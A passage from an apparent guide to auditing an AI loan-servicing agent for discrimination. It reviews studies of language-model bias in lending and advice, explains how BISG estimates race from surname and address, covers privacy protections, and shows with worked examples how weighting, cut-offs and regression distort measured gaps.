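| Act as a fair lending examiner | 14.1 points | 3.8 points |

The instruction to follow ECOA also made the reasons vaguer. The models gave "Other" as the reason significantly more often for minority neighborhoods in 35 of 60 combinations of model, state and group with the instruction, compared with 20 without it.

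These results have substantial limits. The four models are small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and a lender would more likely use a larger one. The prompts left out credit scores and savings, which may have led the models to rely on the neighborhood. They also stated the neighborhood's minority percentage as a number, which is a much stronger cue than a street address. The tests used a generic chat format instead of each model's own, which could have weakened the added instructions in particular.

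### Replies and financial advice

The large test closest to financial servicing messages used emails to a librarian. In *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services*, Wang, Bradley and colleagues (2025) had six models answer emails sent under names meant to signal the sender's sex and one of six racial or ethnic groups. They then trained simple classifiers to guess the sender's group from the words of the reply. If the models wrote differently to different groups, the classifiers should beat chance.

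The classifiers barely beat chance at identifying a user's race from the models' replies. Random guessing would be right 16.7% of the time, and the only significant result was 18.6%, for Llama 3.1. One model showed slight gender stereotyping. The classifiers did detect differences between replies to students, faculty and other library users, so the method can pick up some changes in writing. Human librarians did worse on race in a 2006 experiment cited by Wang and colleagues, in which they gave less complete and less courteous answers to people with African American and Arab names.

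This finding is weaker than it looks. The team chose first names by sex alone, leaving the surname as the only racial cue, and often gave Black writers a surname more common among white people. The models therefore often had little to indicate that a writer was Black. The questions, such as one about a city's population in 1963, also left little room for a better or worse answer. And a classifier that counts words could miss a single omitted offer, which is the outcome that matters for the hardship plan.

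Tests of customer service and general advice have found differences in quality and tone. Harvey and colleagues asked Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, 720 versions of common questions in standard English and five other dialects. Rufus gave worse answers to questions in the other dialects, and typing errors widened the gap. It gave washing instructions when asked in standard English whether a jacket was machine washable, but offered links to different jackets when asked "this here jacket machine washable?" *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) compared GPT-4 and Llama across eight stated identities. Neither model refused anyone, but the tone of their answers varied with the stated identity.

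Language models give slightly different financial advice to men and women. *The Worth of a “Wo”* (Foltyn and Olsson, 2026) tested 33 models with prompts that differed only in whether they said "man" or "woman". The models advised women to put 1.8 percentage points less of their money into equity funds. The gap appeared in both older and newer models, and it shrank but did not disappear when the prompt gave more information about the investor.

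*The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026) reports a much larger figure. It contains 31,734 answers from GPT-4o to invented people in India. The model gave advice and estimated each person's finances. On average, it estimated that men started with 60.1% more resources than otherwise identical women. The medians differed by only 8%, so a few very high estimates account for much of the average gap. That gap fell to 2.5% in profiles that named the person's district. Mahajan attributes the fall to the added location, but those profiles also described only young people, while the others ranged up to age 70, where the gap was widest.

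Mahajan's evidence about the wording of the advice is mixed. A model judge rated the answers as steering women toward cautious saving and men toward investment and business, and human reviewers agreed with 97% of a sample of its verdicts. But a keyword count showed little difference in the topics covered. The texts written for men and women also had a low similarity score, 0.44 out of 1. Without a score for two answers to the same prompt, it is unclear how much of the difference is ordinary variation.

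The way people write their prompts can affect a model's advice more than a gender label does. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-5.2's recommendations to men and women. The gender label on otherwise identical prompts accounted for a third of the difference in recommended equity shares, and differences between the prompts men and women wrote accounted for the rest. A name-swap test would have found only the effect of the label. The effect of the prompts may be legitimate if people asked for different things, or a problem if the model misinterpreted how some people asked.

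Researchers have also built agents for debt collection itself. *Everyone is unique* (2026) rates simulated collectors on whether they acknowledge the debtor's feelings, reduce tension and use clear language, all of which an auditor could compare across groups. It also describes types of debtor behavior, including "false compliance" (agreeing to pay without any plan to do so) and "shift responsibility" (blaming outside events). An agent that sorted borrowers this way could read Vega's message about her reduced hours as either an excuse or a request to negotiate. If her name or grammar influenced that choice, the effect would carry into every later message.

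### How much of the evidence concerns messages

Most of it concerns scores and decisions. The table shows what each of the main audits measured.

| Audit | What the auditors measured | Cue | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Ratings, approvals and rankings | Name | No gap after correction |
| *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* | Pain ratings and opioid decisions | Name or stated race and sex | No gap after correction |
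| Toles and colleagues | Classification of deposits | Name of the payer | 15.7% against 74.0% judged foreign |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Loan decisions and coded reasons | Neighborhood | Average gaps of 0.6 to 12.0 points |
| Foltyn and Olsson | Recommended equity share | Stated gender | 1.8 points lower for women |
| Mahajan | Financial estimates and written advice | Stated gender and caste | Lower estimates for women and lower castes |
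| Wang and colleagues | Words in email replies | Name | Almost no trace of race |
| Harvey and colleagues | Quality of chatbot answers | Dialect | Worse answers outside standard English |
| *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* | Refusals and tone | Stated identity | No refusals, but uneven tone |

Only the last four rows of the table concern text that a person would read. Vohra and Ravikiran, and Agarwal and colleagues, together collected more than 300,000 decisions, while Wang and colleagues analyzed about 14,500 replies and Harvey and colleagues sent 720 questions. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT was far larger, but it left out personal finance. None of these audits had a model write to a borrower about a missed payment, so none directly measures whether a servicing agent would mention a hardship plan.

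### Why the results disagree

Model age and size explain some of the difference. In pain treatment, GPT-2 and GPT-3 showed gaps between groups, but a later test of GPT-4 and Gemini found none. The largest lending gaps come from small models that were already old when Agarwal and colleagues tested them. But the gender gap that Foltyn and Olsson found persisted across model generations, and several of the models that treated foreign names so differently in MortarBench were among the best available in 2026.

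The choice of cue also matters, but not consistently. Kitahara and Yamaguchi found large racial effects when six small models scored job candidates, and traced them mainly to explicit labels of the candidates' race. That would explain why tests that use only names find smaller effects. But the pain study also stated patients' race outright and found no racial effect, and Hofmann's team found that models responded more favorably to a stated identity than to dialect. Explicit labels may do more harm in small models, and larger models may have learned to avoid biased responses to them. No study has varied both model size and type of cue widely enough to settle this.

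Question format was another plausible explanation. An earlier audit of charitable aid found that models favored minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage and did not find it. When they reran the original charity materials, the differences were in the same directions as before but were not statistically significant. They suspect that something in those materials produced the reversal. However, their own rankings allowed ties, unlike those in the earlier study.

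Added context seems to reduce or increase bias depending on what it contains. More facts about an investor shrank the gender gap in Foltyn and Olsson's study, presumably because the models had less to guess. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, details about a selective employer brought out bias. Pressure to be selective gives small differences more influence. A servicing agent may face both effects, since it reads a full payment history but may also have instructions to favor reliable payers.

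Stereotypes seem more useful for some tasks than for others. A name is irrelevant to a city's population but seems relevant to whether money came from abroad. Late-payment messages probably fall in between. The amount due is in the file, but the agent has to judge whether the borrower would benefit from hearing about the plan, and a model might treat a name or neighborhood as a hint about that.

### What carries over to a servicing agent

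An auditor can use these studies to decide what to test. The results for names are reassuring enough that a servicer shouldn't assume its agent is biased, but they do not cover addresses, dialect or payments from relatives with foreign names. Those cues deserve their own tests because they produced some of the largest differences. Small models also need particular attention, including any that a vendor has trained further on financial text, since such training did not prevent bias in the finance version of Llama.

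The Mistral results are a good reason to examine explanations as well as outcomes. If an agent refuses extensions to two groups at the same rate but writes "customer uncooperative" for one and a specific, correctable reason for the other, the second group has a better chance of getting an extension next time. The auditor should add the recorded reason to the codebook and count vague entries by group. The codebook should also cover follow-up messages, because human loan officers' treatment of different groups differed most clearly at that stage.

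In the mortgage audit, an instruction to treat everyone fairly reduced one model's gap and increased another's. Such an instruction is therefore not evidence that an agent treats everyone fairly, and the servicer has to test the agent with the exact instructions it uses.

A test with a three-point equivalence margin could pass an agent whose gap was as large as the human loan officers'. An auditor needs about 2,400 pairs of files to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.8-point gap, compared with 870 for a three-point gap, if the two files get different outcomes in a tenth of the pairs.

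The auditor has to test the servicer's own agent to find the size and direction of any gap. Results for loan approvals or library questions don't show how often this agent tells Vega and Larson about the plan, and results for one version of the agent may not hold for the next. In the pain study, results for a single patient ranged from 6% to 93% depending on the model and its settings. The auditor also needs new tests of Spanish messages and of conversations that continue after the borrower replies, since most of these audits examined a single answer in English.

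## Estimating race and ethnicity from surname and address

To compare the messages that the 40,000 borrowers received across racial and ethnic groups, the auditor needs estimates of each borrower's race or ethnicity, usually from Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). This method, which the RAND Corporation developed in 2009, gives each borrower a probability of belonging to each of six groups: Hispanic of any race, and non-Hispanic white, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, American Indian or Alaska Native, and multiracial.

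### How the calculation works

BISG starts from a census table that lists the share of people with each surname who belong to each racial or ethnic group. In 2020, for example, 91% of people named Garcia were Hispanic, according to the Census Bureau's *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026). The other input is the census count of residents by race in a small area, either a tract of roughly 4,000 people or one of the block groups within it.

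Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence, combines the two:

P(race given surname and place) ∝ P(race given surname) × P(place given race).

The last term is the share of a group's national population that lives in that place. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the auditor calculates the product for each group and divides it by the sum of all the products.

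Suppose 40% of people with a borrower's surname are Black, 50% are white and 10% belong to other groups. The borrower's census tract is home to 6 of every 100,000 Black Americans, 1 of every 100,000 white Americans and 2 of every 100,000 people in the other groups.

| Group | Share of people with the surname | Residents per 100,000 of the group nationally | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
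| Black | 40% | 6 | 2.4 | 77% |
| White | 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 16% |
| Other | 10% | 2 | 0.2 | 6% |

Based on surname alone, the borrower was slightly more likely to be white, but adding the address reversed that. The resulting 77% probability is below an 80% cut-off, so threshold classification would not assign this borrower to any group.

It is easy to mistakenly use the tract's racial makeup as the last term. With national populations of about 40 million Black, 190 million white and 100 million other residents, this tract has about 2,400 Black, 1,900 white and 2,000 other residents, so it is 38% Black. Multiplying the surname shares by this makeup would give the borrower only a 45% chance of being Black. The surname shares already reflect each group's national size, and the tract's makeup would count it a second time.

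The formula assumes that surname and place are independent within a racial group. For example, it assumes that Black people named Jones are spread across the country the same way as Black people generally. This assumption is often false. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Asian Americans named Kim, who are more concentrated in Los Angeles's Koreatown than Asian Americans as a whole. BISG therefore underestimates the chance that a Kim living there is Asian.

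### Preparing the borrowers' data

The auditor first cleans the surnames. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) describes removing special characters and suffixes such as "Jr." and then looking up the first part of a compound name in the surname table. The CFPB tries the second part only if the first isn't there. A borrower named Vega-Larson therefore gets the probabilities for Vega, and one named Larson-Vega gets those for Larson.

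Geocoding software then places each address on the census map. If it finds the exact building, the CFPB uses the adult population of the block group. If it finds only the street or the ZIP code, the CFPB uses the adult population of the whole ZIP code, which is much less informative about any one resident. The software can match a post office box only to a ZIP code.

When the CFPB tried its method on 216,798 mortgage applications, it had to exclude 12% of them, almost all because the surname wasn't in the census table. Only 66 were excluded because of the address. At that rate, the auto-loan servicer would have to exclude about 4,800 borrowers. They would not be a random sample, because the table leaves out surnames with fewer than 100 holders, which are more common in immigrant communities. In *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) found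 that 16% to 18% of Asian voters in North Carolina and Florida had unlisted surnames, compared with 6% to 11% of white voters.

It is better to keep borrowers with unlisted surnames in the audit. BISG's inventors gave every unlisted surname the racial makeup of the whole unlisted population. An auditor can calculate that makeup by subtracting the counts for listed surnames from the national totals. About a quarter of the unlisted population is Hispanic.

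Joint accounts also need a rule for whose probability to use. If one borrower on a loan is 90% likely to be Hispanic and the other is 5% likely, the average of 47.5% describes neither of them. For an audit of messages, the simplest rule is to use the probability for the person the message addresses. The auditor should record this rule in the dated document before comparing groups.

The tables also go out of date. Between 2010 and 2020, all but one of the fastest-growing surnames among the 1,000 most common were predominantly Asian. The CFPB's examiners relied on surnames from the 2000 census until March 2017. Its public code now combines 2020 population counts with the 2010 surname list and 5,155 additional names from the 2000 list. An auditor can now use 2020 data for both surnames and population, because the Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census*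 (2026) covers 156,621 surnames. Comparisons over time will get harder after the 2030 census, which will ask about race and Hispanic origin in a single question.

Finally, the auditor has to decide how to use the probabilities. In a weighted estimate, the borrower in the example counts as 0.77 of a Black borrower, 0.16 of a white borrower and 0.06 of a borrower from another group. An 80% cut-off excludes the borrower because none of the probabilities reaches 80%. *Assessing Fair Lending Risks Using Race/Ethnicity Proxies* (Zhang, 2018) proposed assigning everyone to their most probable group, which would classify this borrower as Black. A cut-off or Zhang's rule gives the auditor a simple list of people in each group, but both ignore how uncertain each estimate was.

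### Variants and what they repair

Surnames only weakly predict whether someone is Black, because Black and white Americans often share them. First names differ more between the two groups, as *Can We Trust Race Prediction?* (2023) points out. Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG) therefore also multiplies by P(first name given race). Suppose the borrower's first name is three times as common among Black Americans as in the other groups. The products become 7.2, 0.5 and 0.2, and the probability that the borrower is Black rises from 77% to 91%, which passes the cut-off.

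BIFSG used to depend on a first-name list drawn from about 2.7 million mortgage records. The 2020 census tables cover 53,615 first names and about 90% of the population. Adding first names requires a stronger assumption, that first name, surname and place are all independent within a racial or ethnic group. Dasanaike and Imai consider this especially doubtful for Asian Americans, since Korean and Vietnamese surnames tend to go with different first names.

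Census errors can also make the formula wrongly rule out a race. If the census recorded no Black residents in a block group, the formula gives everyone there a zero probability of being Black, whatever their name. The census often undercounts minority groups, according to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024), and the Census Bureau adds noise to its name tables to protect confidentiality. A fully Bayesian version, fBISG, treats the published figures as imperfect measurements. It also adds names from the voter files of six Southern states, so fewer surnames are unlisted.

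*A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (Greengard and Gelman, 2023) addresses the independence assumption. It uses voter files to count how many people with each surname live in each place, which BISG has to assume. The method, called raking, repeatedly rescales the estimates until they agree with the known totals for surname by place, race by surname and race by place. For voters who had reported their own race, the results were more accurate than BISG's. However, the correction depends on the quality of those totals, and voter files leave out noncitizens, many of whom have car loans.

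Other versions adapt the estimates to the setting, since people behind on car loans differ from the general population that the census counts. *Observing Context* proposes two models that do this, and Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, use starting probabilities that vary with income. An auditor could do the same using incomes from borrowers' credit applications, though some will be years old.

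For unlisted surnames, Dasanaike and Imai use a text embedding model, which turns each name into a list of numbers so that names of similar form or origin get similar lists, and then train a second model to predict race from those numbers. Among North Carolina voters with unlisted surnames, standard BISG estimates of a tract's Hispanic share were off by an average of 12.2 percentage points. The new method reduced the average error to 9.6 points using surnames and 3.0 points using full names. The full-name model was trained on data from voters in four Southern states, so it will probably be less accurate elsewhere.

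### Sex, age and the attributes out of reach

The CFPB estimates sex from first names, using Social Security Administration records of baby names. The 2020 census also counted first names by sex. Most of the common names belong almost entirely to men or to women, but a few, such as Quinn and Harley, are split nearly evenly. A servicer that has a customer's date of birth on file doesn't need to estimate age.

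The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also prohibits discrimination based on religion, national origin, marital status, income from public assistance, and the good-faith exercise of consumer credit rights. The last two may appear in a borrower's file as a benefit payment or a billing dispute, and the application may record marital status. BISG provides only partial information about national origin because it puts Korean, Indian and Vietnamese Americans in one category.

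In *ℓBISG*, Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) show how to estimate membership in additional groups when a list of typical names exists for each one. They tested the method on Chinese and Japanese residents in the 1900 US census and on religious sects in Lebanon's voter file. The method would be hard to apply to religion in the United States, because the census doesn't ask about it and most Christian, Jewish and nonreligious families share many names. Names and addresses also don't reveal disability, which is a protected characteristic in mortgage lending under the Fair Housing Act.

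### How accurate the estimates are

The CFPB's 2014 assessment covered the 190,435 mortgage applicants who remained after the losses described above, all of whom had a race on record. The table shows how an 80% cut-off performed.

| Recorded group | Applicants | Share the cut-off found | Share of those assigned to the group who belonged to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 157,856 | 88% | 97% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 8,646 | 73% | 85% |
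| Hispanic | 11,073 | 65% | 87% |
| Black | 11,871 | 39% | 89% |
| Multiracial | 741 | None | None of 3 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 248 | 1 person | 1 of 6 |

Classifications based on the cut-off were usually correct, but they missed most Black applicants. The cut-off also understated how well BISG distinguishes between groups. For a random pair of one Black and one non-Black applicant from the CFPB's data, BISG gave the Black applicant the higher probability of being Black 95% of the time. The equivalent figures for white, Hispanic and Asian applicants were between 94% and 97%. For Native American and multiracial applicants they were 68%, compared with 50% for random guessing, so no cut-off could make the method useful for those groups.

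How much surname and address each contribute to the estimate depends on the group. For Black applicants, the correlation between estimated and recorded race was 0.40 using surname alone, 0.58 using address alone and 0.70 using both. For Asian applicants, it was 0.81 using surname alone and only 0.83 using both. Poor address data is therefore a bigger concern when estimating race for Black borrowers than for Asian borrowers.

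The probabilities were also somewhat too high for minority groups. Among applicants with a 70% to 80% probability of being Black, like the borrower in the example, 68% were. Adding up everyone's probabilities gave 14,262 Black applicants, 20% too many, while the cut-off assigned only 5,210 people to that group. The CFPB said the overcount was likely because mortgage applicants are more likely to be white than the people covered by the census figures. Zhang, an economist at the OCC, a federal bank regulator, also used mortgage data and found that BISG predicted recorded race better than surname alone, address alone, or a simpler combination of the two.

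In *Imputing Race*, Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez (2026) tested several methods on 267,212 pandemic relief loans to small businesses whose owners had reported their race. Every method underestimated the number of Black owners, the opposite of the CFPB's error. Black owners made up 24% of the sample, about twice the Black share of the national population. BISG was at a disadvantage because the comparison used business addresses and whole ZIP codes, and assigned each owner to the most probable group. Still, borrowers who are late on auto loans could differ from the census population in either direction, so the servicer can't assume that its estimates err in the same direction as the CFPB's.

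Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez also found that no method was best for every group. BIFSG classified Black and white owners most accurately, but surname alone did better than BISG or BIFSG for Hispanic and Asian owners. Two machine-learning tools mostly did worse than simpler methods. One of them, NamePrism, put the Black share at 3%.

The largest recent test shows that accuracy also depends on sex. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) applied BIFSG with 2020 census names to more than 38 million voters in six states.

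| Reported group | Women classified correctly | Men classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| White | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| Hispanic | 79.0% | 85.8% |
| Black | 77.8% | 76.0% |
| Asian | 55.2% | 64.8% |

Much of the difference comes from marriage. If a Hispanic woman marries a white man named Larson and takes his name, BIFSG will probably classify her as white. Dasanaike tested this in North Carolina's voter files on women who had changed their surnames and lived with a man of another race who shared the new one. BIFSG classified 10.9% of the Hispanic women correctly by their current surname and 50.6% by their earlier one. For Asian women, the figures were 13.5% and 40.1%. If the servicer's files include former names, the auditor can run the estimates with current and then former names and see how much the results change.

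Errors can also vary with income. Among voters with unlisted surnames, Dasanaike and Imai found that standard BISG performed worst for white people in the poorest tracts and for Black and Hispanic people in the richest tracts. Such errors can distort a measured gap in who hears about the hardship plan, even in a very large sample.

An auditor may be able to check the estimates for some of a servicer's borrowers against voter files from Alabama, Florida, Georgia, Louisiana, North Carolina and South Carolina, which record voters' self-reported race. Counsel should first confirm that each state permits this use. The matched borrowers will all be registered voters in the South, so the results may not hold for other borrowers.

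### Privacy and access to the estimates

Borrowers give their names and addresses to pay for a car, and few would expect the servicer to use them to estimate race. The estimate may be wrong, and the borrower has no chance to correct it. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) raises similar validity and ethical objections to inferring personal characteristics from names. Three of its authors are trans and expect that common inference tools could not interpret their names correctly. Storing an estimate also creates a new risk of discrimination, because an employee or the agent could act on it.

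Without some estimate, however, the servicer couldn't tell whether its agent was withholding the plan from Hispanic borrowers, who would be the ones harmed. The privacy objection is therefore stronger against adding a race to a person's file than against calculating group totals, which an auditor can do without keeping a label for any individual.

Badrinarayanan and colleagues built such a system for LinkedIn, where only about 6% of US members had reported their race. The software calculates BISG probabilities when a test begins and never writes them to disk. LinkedIn had rejected an alternative that would have inferred a race for each member and assigned it to them. One team holds the data on race, and another holds the results of the AI system under test. They exchange encrypted data through secure two-party computation, so neither team sees a member's identity, race probabilities and results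 together. LinkedIn also adds random noise to members' self-reported race, requires approval for each new measurement, keeps only group totals and lets members opt out.

Other companies have divided the work differently. Airbnb had an outside partner judge guests' perceived race. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how Meta's advertising system sends batches of users' surnames and ZIP codes to a separate BISG tool, which returns only noisy totals for each group.

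An auto-loan servicer could get much of the same protection with less engineering. An audit team outside the collections department, or an outside firm, would receive names and addresses under random record numbers and calculate the probabilities. It would then use the record numbers to match the probabilities to the coded messages, which contain no names after blinding, and send back only group totals. Neither the agent's tools nor the people who write its instructions, edit its drafts or call borrowers should have access to this data. The servicer should also keep the estimates out of the files the agent reads, its saved summaries, and any data a vendor uses to train the next version.

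Totals can still expose people if the groups are small. A rate for the three Asian borrowers in one county comes close to describing each of them, so the audit team should set a minimum group size. Adding random noise also protects people, but it distorts rates more in small groups. An error of 10 borrowers changes the rate for 8,000 Hispanic borrowers by about a tenth of a percentage point, but it changes the rate for a group of 50 by 20 points.

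With the estimates locked away, the agent can still infer ethnicity. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) reports that language models can do this from individual records without special training. Locking the estimates away only prevents the audit from giving the agent, or anyone who supervises it, another reason to treat Vega and Larson differently.

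## How errors in the estimates distort a measured gap

The audit team can use the code for each message and the race probability for each borrower to calculate how often each group heard about the hardship plan. The usual methods can give the wrong gap even if every probability is correct and the servicer has millions of borrowers. Whether they overstate or understate the gap depends on what the agent reacts to.

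### The error in a weighted estimate

BISG gives the same probability to everyone who shares a surname and a census tract (a cell). If a cell is 80% Black, a weighted estimate counts each message to anyone in it as 0.8 of a message to a Black borrower. This causes an error if Black borrowers in the cell hear about the plan more or less often than the others.

Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, derived the size of the error. Suppose a share *p* of a cell's borrowers are Black and the agent tells a share *m* of the cell about the plan. A weighted estimate in effect assumes that *p* × *m* of the borrowers are both Black and told. The real share is

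*p* × *m* + Cov(Black, told).

The covariance is negative if the Black borrowers in the cell hear about the plan less often than the others, positive if they hear more often, and zero if there is no difference. To get a rate for all Black borrowers, the auditor averages these shares across cells, in proportion to the cells' size, and divides by the Black share of all borrowers. The *p* × *m* terms cancel when the true rate is subtracted from the weighted one, which leaves

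weighted rate − true rate = −(average covariance within cells) / (Black share of all borrowers).

An example with two cells of 1,000 borrowers each shows the effect. The first cell is 80% Black and 20% white, and the second is 20% Black and 80% white. The agent in this example reacts only to name and address, so everyone in a cell has the same chance of hearing about the plan, 60% in the first cell and 70% in the second. Of the 1,000 Black borrowers, 800 are in the first cell, so their true rate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 70% = 62%. The rate for white borrowers is 68%, so the true gap is 6 points. The covariance is zero in both cells, so the weighted estimate is also 6 points.

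Now suppose the agent ignores names and addresses but reacts to something tied more closely to race, such as dialect. It tells 60% of Black borrowers and 70% of white borrowers in both cells, so the true gap is 10 points. The overall rate is 62% in the first cell and 68% in the second. The weighted rate is 0.8 × 62% + 0.2 × 68% = 63.2% for Black borrowers and 66.8% for white borrowers, so the weighted gap is only 3.6 points.

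The formula gives the same answer. In each cell, the covariance for Black borrowers is 0.8 × 0.2 × (−10), or −1.6 points. Dividing by their 50% share of all borrowers and reversing the sign gives an error of +3.2 points, which is the difference between 63.2% and 60%. The error for white borrowers is −3.2 points.

When the gap is the same in every cell, a weighted estimate recovers a fraction of it equal to the squared correlation between the estimated probability of group membership and actual membership. The correlation in the example is 0.6, so the estimate recovers 36% of the gap. In the CFPB's mortgage data, the correlation for Black applicants was 0.70, so a weighted estimate would recover about half of such a gap between Black applicants and everyone else.

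Weights can also overstate a gap. Chen and colleagues describe a lender that approves far more loans in a rich neighborhood than in a poor one, but slightly favors the disadvantaged group within each. The true gap is 10 points, but a weighted estimate would be 18.4. Something similar could happen at the servicer if the agent wrote worse messages to some neighborhoods while employees took extra care with the Black borrowers they spoke to there.

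### Why a cut-off gives a different answer

An 80% cut-off assigns everyone in the first cell to the Black group and everyone in the second to the white group. When the agent reacts only to name and address, the auditor compares 60% with 70% and reports a gap of 10 points instead of 6. The gap is overstated because the cut-off leaves 200 Black borrowers who heard about the plan more often than other Black borrowers out of the Black group, and 200 white borrowers who heard about it less often than other white borrowers out of the white group.

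When the agent reacts to dialect, grouping borrowers by the cut-off gives rates of 62% and 68%, a gap of 6 points instead of 10. The gap shrinks because borrowers placed in the wrong group still have the rate of their true group, which makes the two groups look more alike.

A real agent may respond to dialect as well as to name and address. If name and address lower the rate by 5 points and dialect lowers it by another 5, the true gap is 8 points, and the cut-off also gives a gap of 8 points, but only because the two errors happen to cancel. A different cut-off or mix of neighborhoods would change the balance between the errors, and an auditor without race data could not tell whether they cancel.

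### Using name-swap tests to predict the direction

The tests with swapped cues can help the auditor judge which way the estimates are likely to be wrong. If changing the name or address changes how often the agent mentions the plan, and changing the dialect doesn't, a weighted estimate should be close. If only changing the dialect has an effect, the weighted estimate and the estimate from a cut-off are both probably too small.

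A weighted estimate is reliable only if the probabilities account for every cue that differs between groups and affects the message. BISG leaves out first names, so if the agent reacts to "Marisol" as well as "Vega", the auditor should use the version that includes them. Preferred language is harder to account for, because the auditor would need accurate race probabilities for Spanish speakers and English speakers with the same name and tract.

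Chen and colleagues point out that weights are exactly right for a program that uses only information that also goes into the race estimate. But a servicing agent reads the whole file, and even one that ignores dialect may react to payment history. If Black borrowers have used up more of their extensions than white borrowers in the same cell, the covariance isn't zero, and weights understate the overall gap. Part of that gap may be lawful, but the auditor needs an accurate total before working out how much.

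### Corrections that rely on surnames

Some newer methods try to recover the full gap. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same race, location and other recorded characteristics. A Black borrower named Smith would then have the same chance of hearing about the plan as a Black borrower named Washington who lives in the same tract and has the same other recorded characteristics.

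Under that assumption, differences between surnames reveal the difference between races. Suppose the two cells are two surnames in one tract, and the agent reacts to dialect. If *b* and *w* are the rates for Black and white borrowers, then

0.8*b* + 0.2*w* = 62%

0.2*b* + 0.8*w* = 68%.

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.6 × (*w* − *b*) = 6 points, so the gap is 10 points, which is correct. Real data contain thousands of surnames. The full method, BIRDiE, finds the group rates that best fit the data while keeping every rate between 0% and 100%.

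McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on a million North Carolina voters who had reported their race. Black voters were 54.6 percentage points more likely than white voters to be registered Democrats. Weighting gave an estimate of 24.1 points, assigning everyone to the most probable group gave 32.5, and the better version of BIRDiE gave 48.5. The race estimates were not especially bad, since the most probable group was correct for almost 80% of voters. Weighting underestimated the gap because Black and white voters with the same surname and neighborhood often choose different parties.

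Party registration suits the method because nobody assigns voters to a party by surname, but a servicing agent reads the surname. If it tells 60% of one cell and 70% of the other because of the names, the same equations give a gap of 10 / 0.6, or 16.7 points, when the true gap is 6. The method attributes the whole difference between surnames to race, even though white and Black borrowers with the same surname were treated alike. McCartan and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption rules out discrimination based on names. For an agent that reacts to names, this assumption is less credible than the one behind weighting, although *ℓBISG*, which uses BIRDiE to estimate gaps, says it is often more credible.

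McCartan and colleagues also offer a partial check. The auditor sorts surnames by likely national origin, such as Japanese or Indian within the Asian group, and tests whether adjusting for origin changes the result. The check is useful if outcomes vary by national origin, but less so if the agent reacts to how strongly a surname suggests that someone is Black, because the method relies on that same variation to estimate the gap.

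Fisher and colleagues reach a similar estimate with an ordinary regression of the outcome on the race probabilities, without assigning anyone to a group. With two groups and accurate probabilities, this amounts to dividing the weighted gap by the squared correlation described above. The regression correctly adjusts the gap from 3.6 points to 10 if the agent reacts to dialect, but wrongly adjusts it from 6 points to 16.7 if the agent reacts to names.

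| What the agent reacts to | True gap | Weighted estimate | 80% cut-off | Regression on probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and address | 6 points | 6 points | 10 points | 16.7 points |
| Dialect | 10 points | 3.6 points | 6 points | 10 points |
| Both, half as strongly | 8 points | 4.8 points | 8 points | 13.3 points |

The regression requires that neither surname nor place affects the outcome directly. In a simulation by Fisher and colleagues, one neighborhood had a different approval rate for reasons unrelated to race. Once that difference reached about 30 percentage points, the regression did worse than weights or a cut-off. Fisher and colleagues suggest estimating race from surnames alone if place affects the outcome directly, but this makes the results less stable and doesn't help if the agent reacts to surnames.

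The team, who work for the software company Stratyfy, also tested the regression on 54,248 mortgage applications from Los Angeles, where Black applicants' approval rate was 86.9% of white applicants' rate. Estimates of this ratio were typically off by 10.6 percentage points using weights with standard probabilities, and by 2.2 points using the regression with probabilities adjusted for income. But the public data contained no surnames, so the team randomly assigned artificial ones based on each applicant's race. Those surnames could not have influenced any lender, so the test shows how well the method works when its assumption about surnames holds. It cannot show whether that assumption holds for an agent that greets borrowers by name.

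### Errors in real lending and insurance data

Chen and colleagues found the pattern their formulas predict in about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. They estimated each applicant's race from the census tract alone and compared the results with the race on record. Cut-offs overstated the gaps in approval between white and Black or Hispanic applicants, mainly because approval rates were lower in tracts where more Black and Hispanic people lived. Weights understated the gaps, because most people lived in tracts where lenders approved white applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbors.

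Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% made the overstatement worse and increased the share of applicants left unclassified from 6.5% to 63%. For Asian applicants, who were less segregated, the weights were nearly right and the cut-offs erred in both directions. An auditor therefore can't assume that the error will be the same size for different groups.

In small business lending, by contrast, classifying applicants with BISG understated the gap in approval rates. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, studied applications made through the online marketplace Lendio between 2017 and 2019. The applications didn't record race, so the team matched about 12,000 applicants to their LinkedIn photographs, used software to judge whether each person was Black, and had people review the results. Black applicants' approval rate was 2.3 percentage points lower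 when race was judged from photographs but 1.3 points lower when it was estimated with BISG, so BISG understated the gap by 43%.

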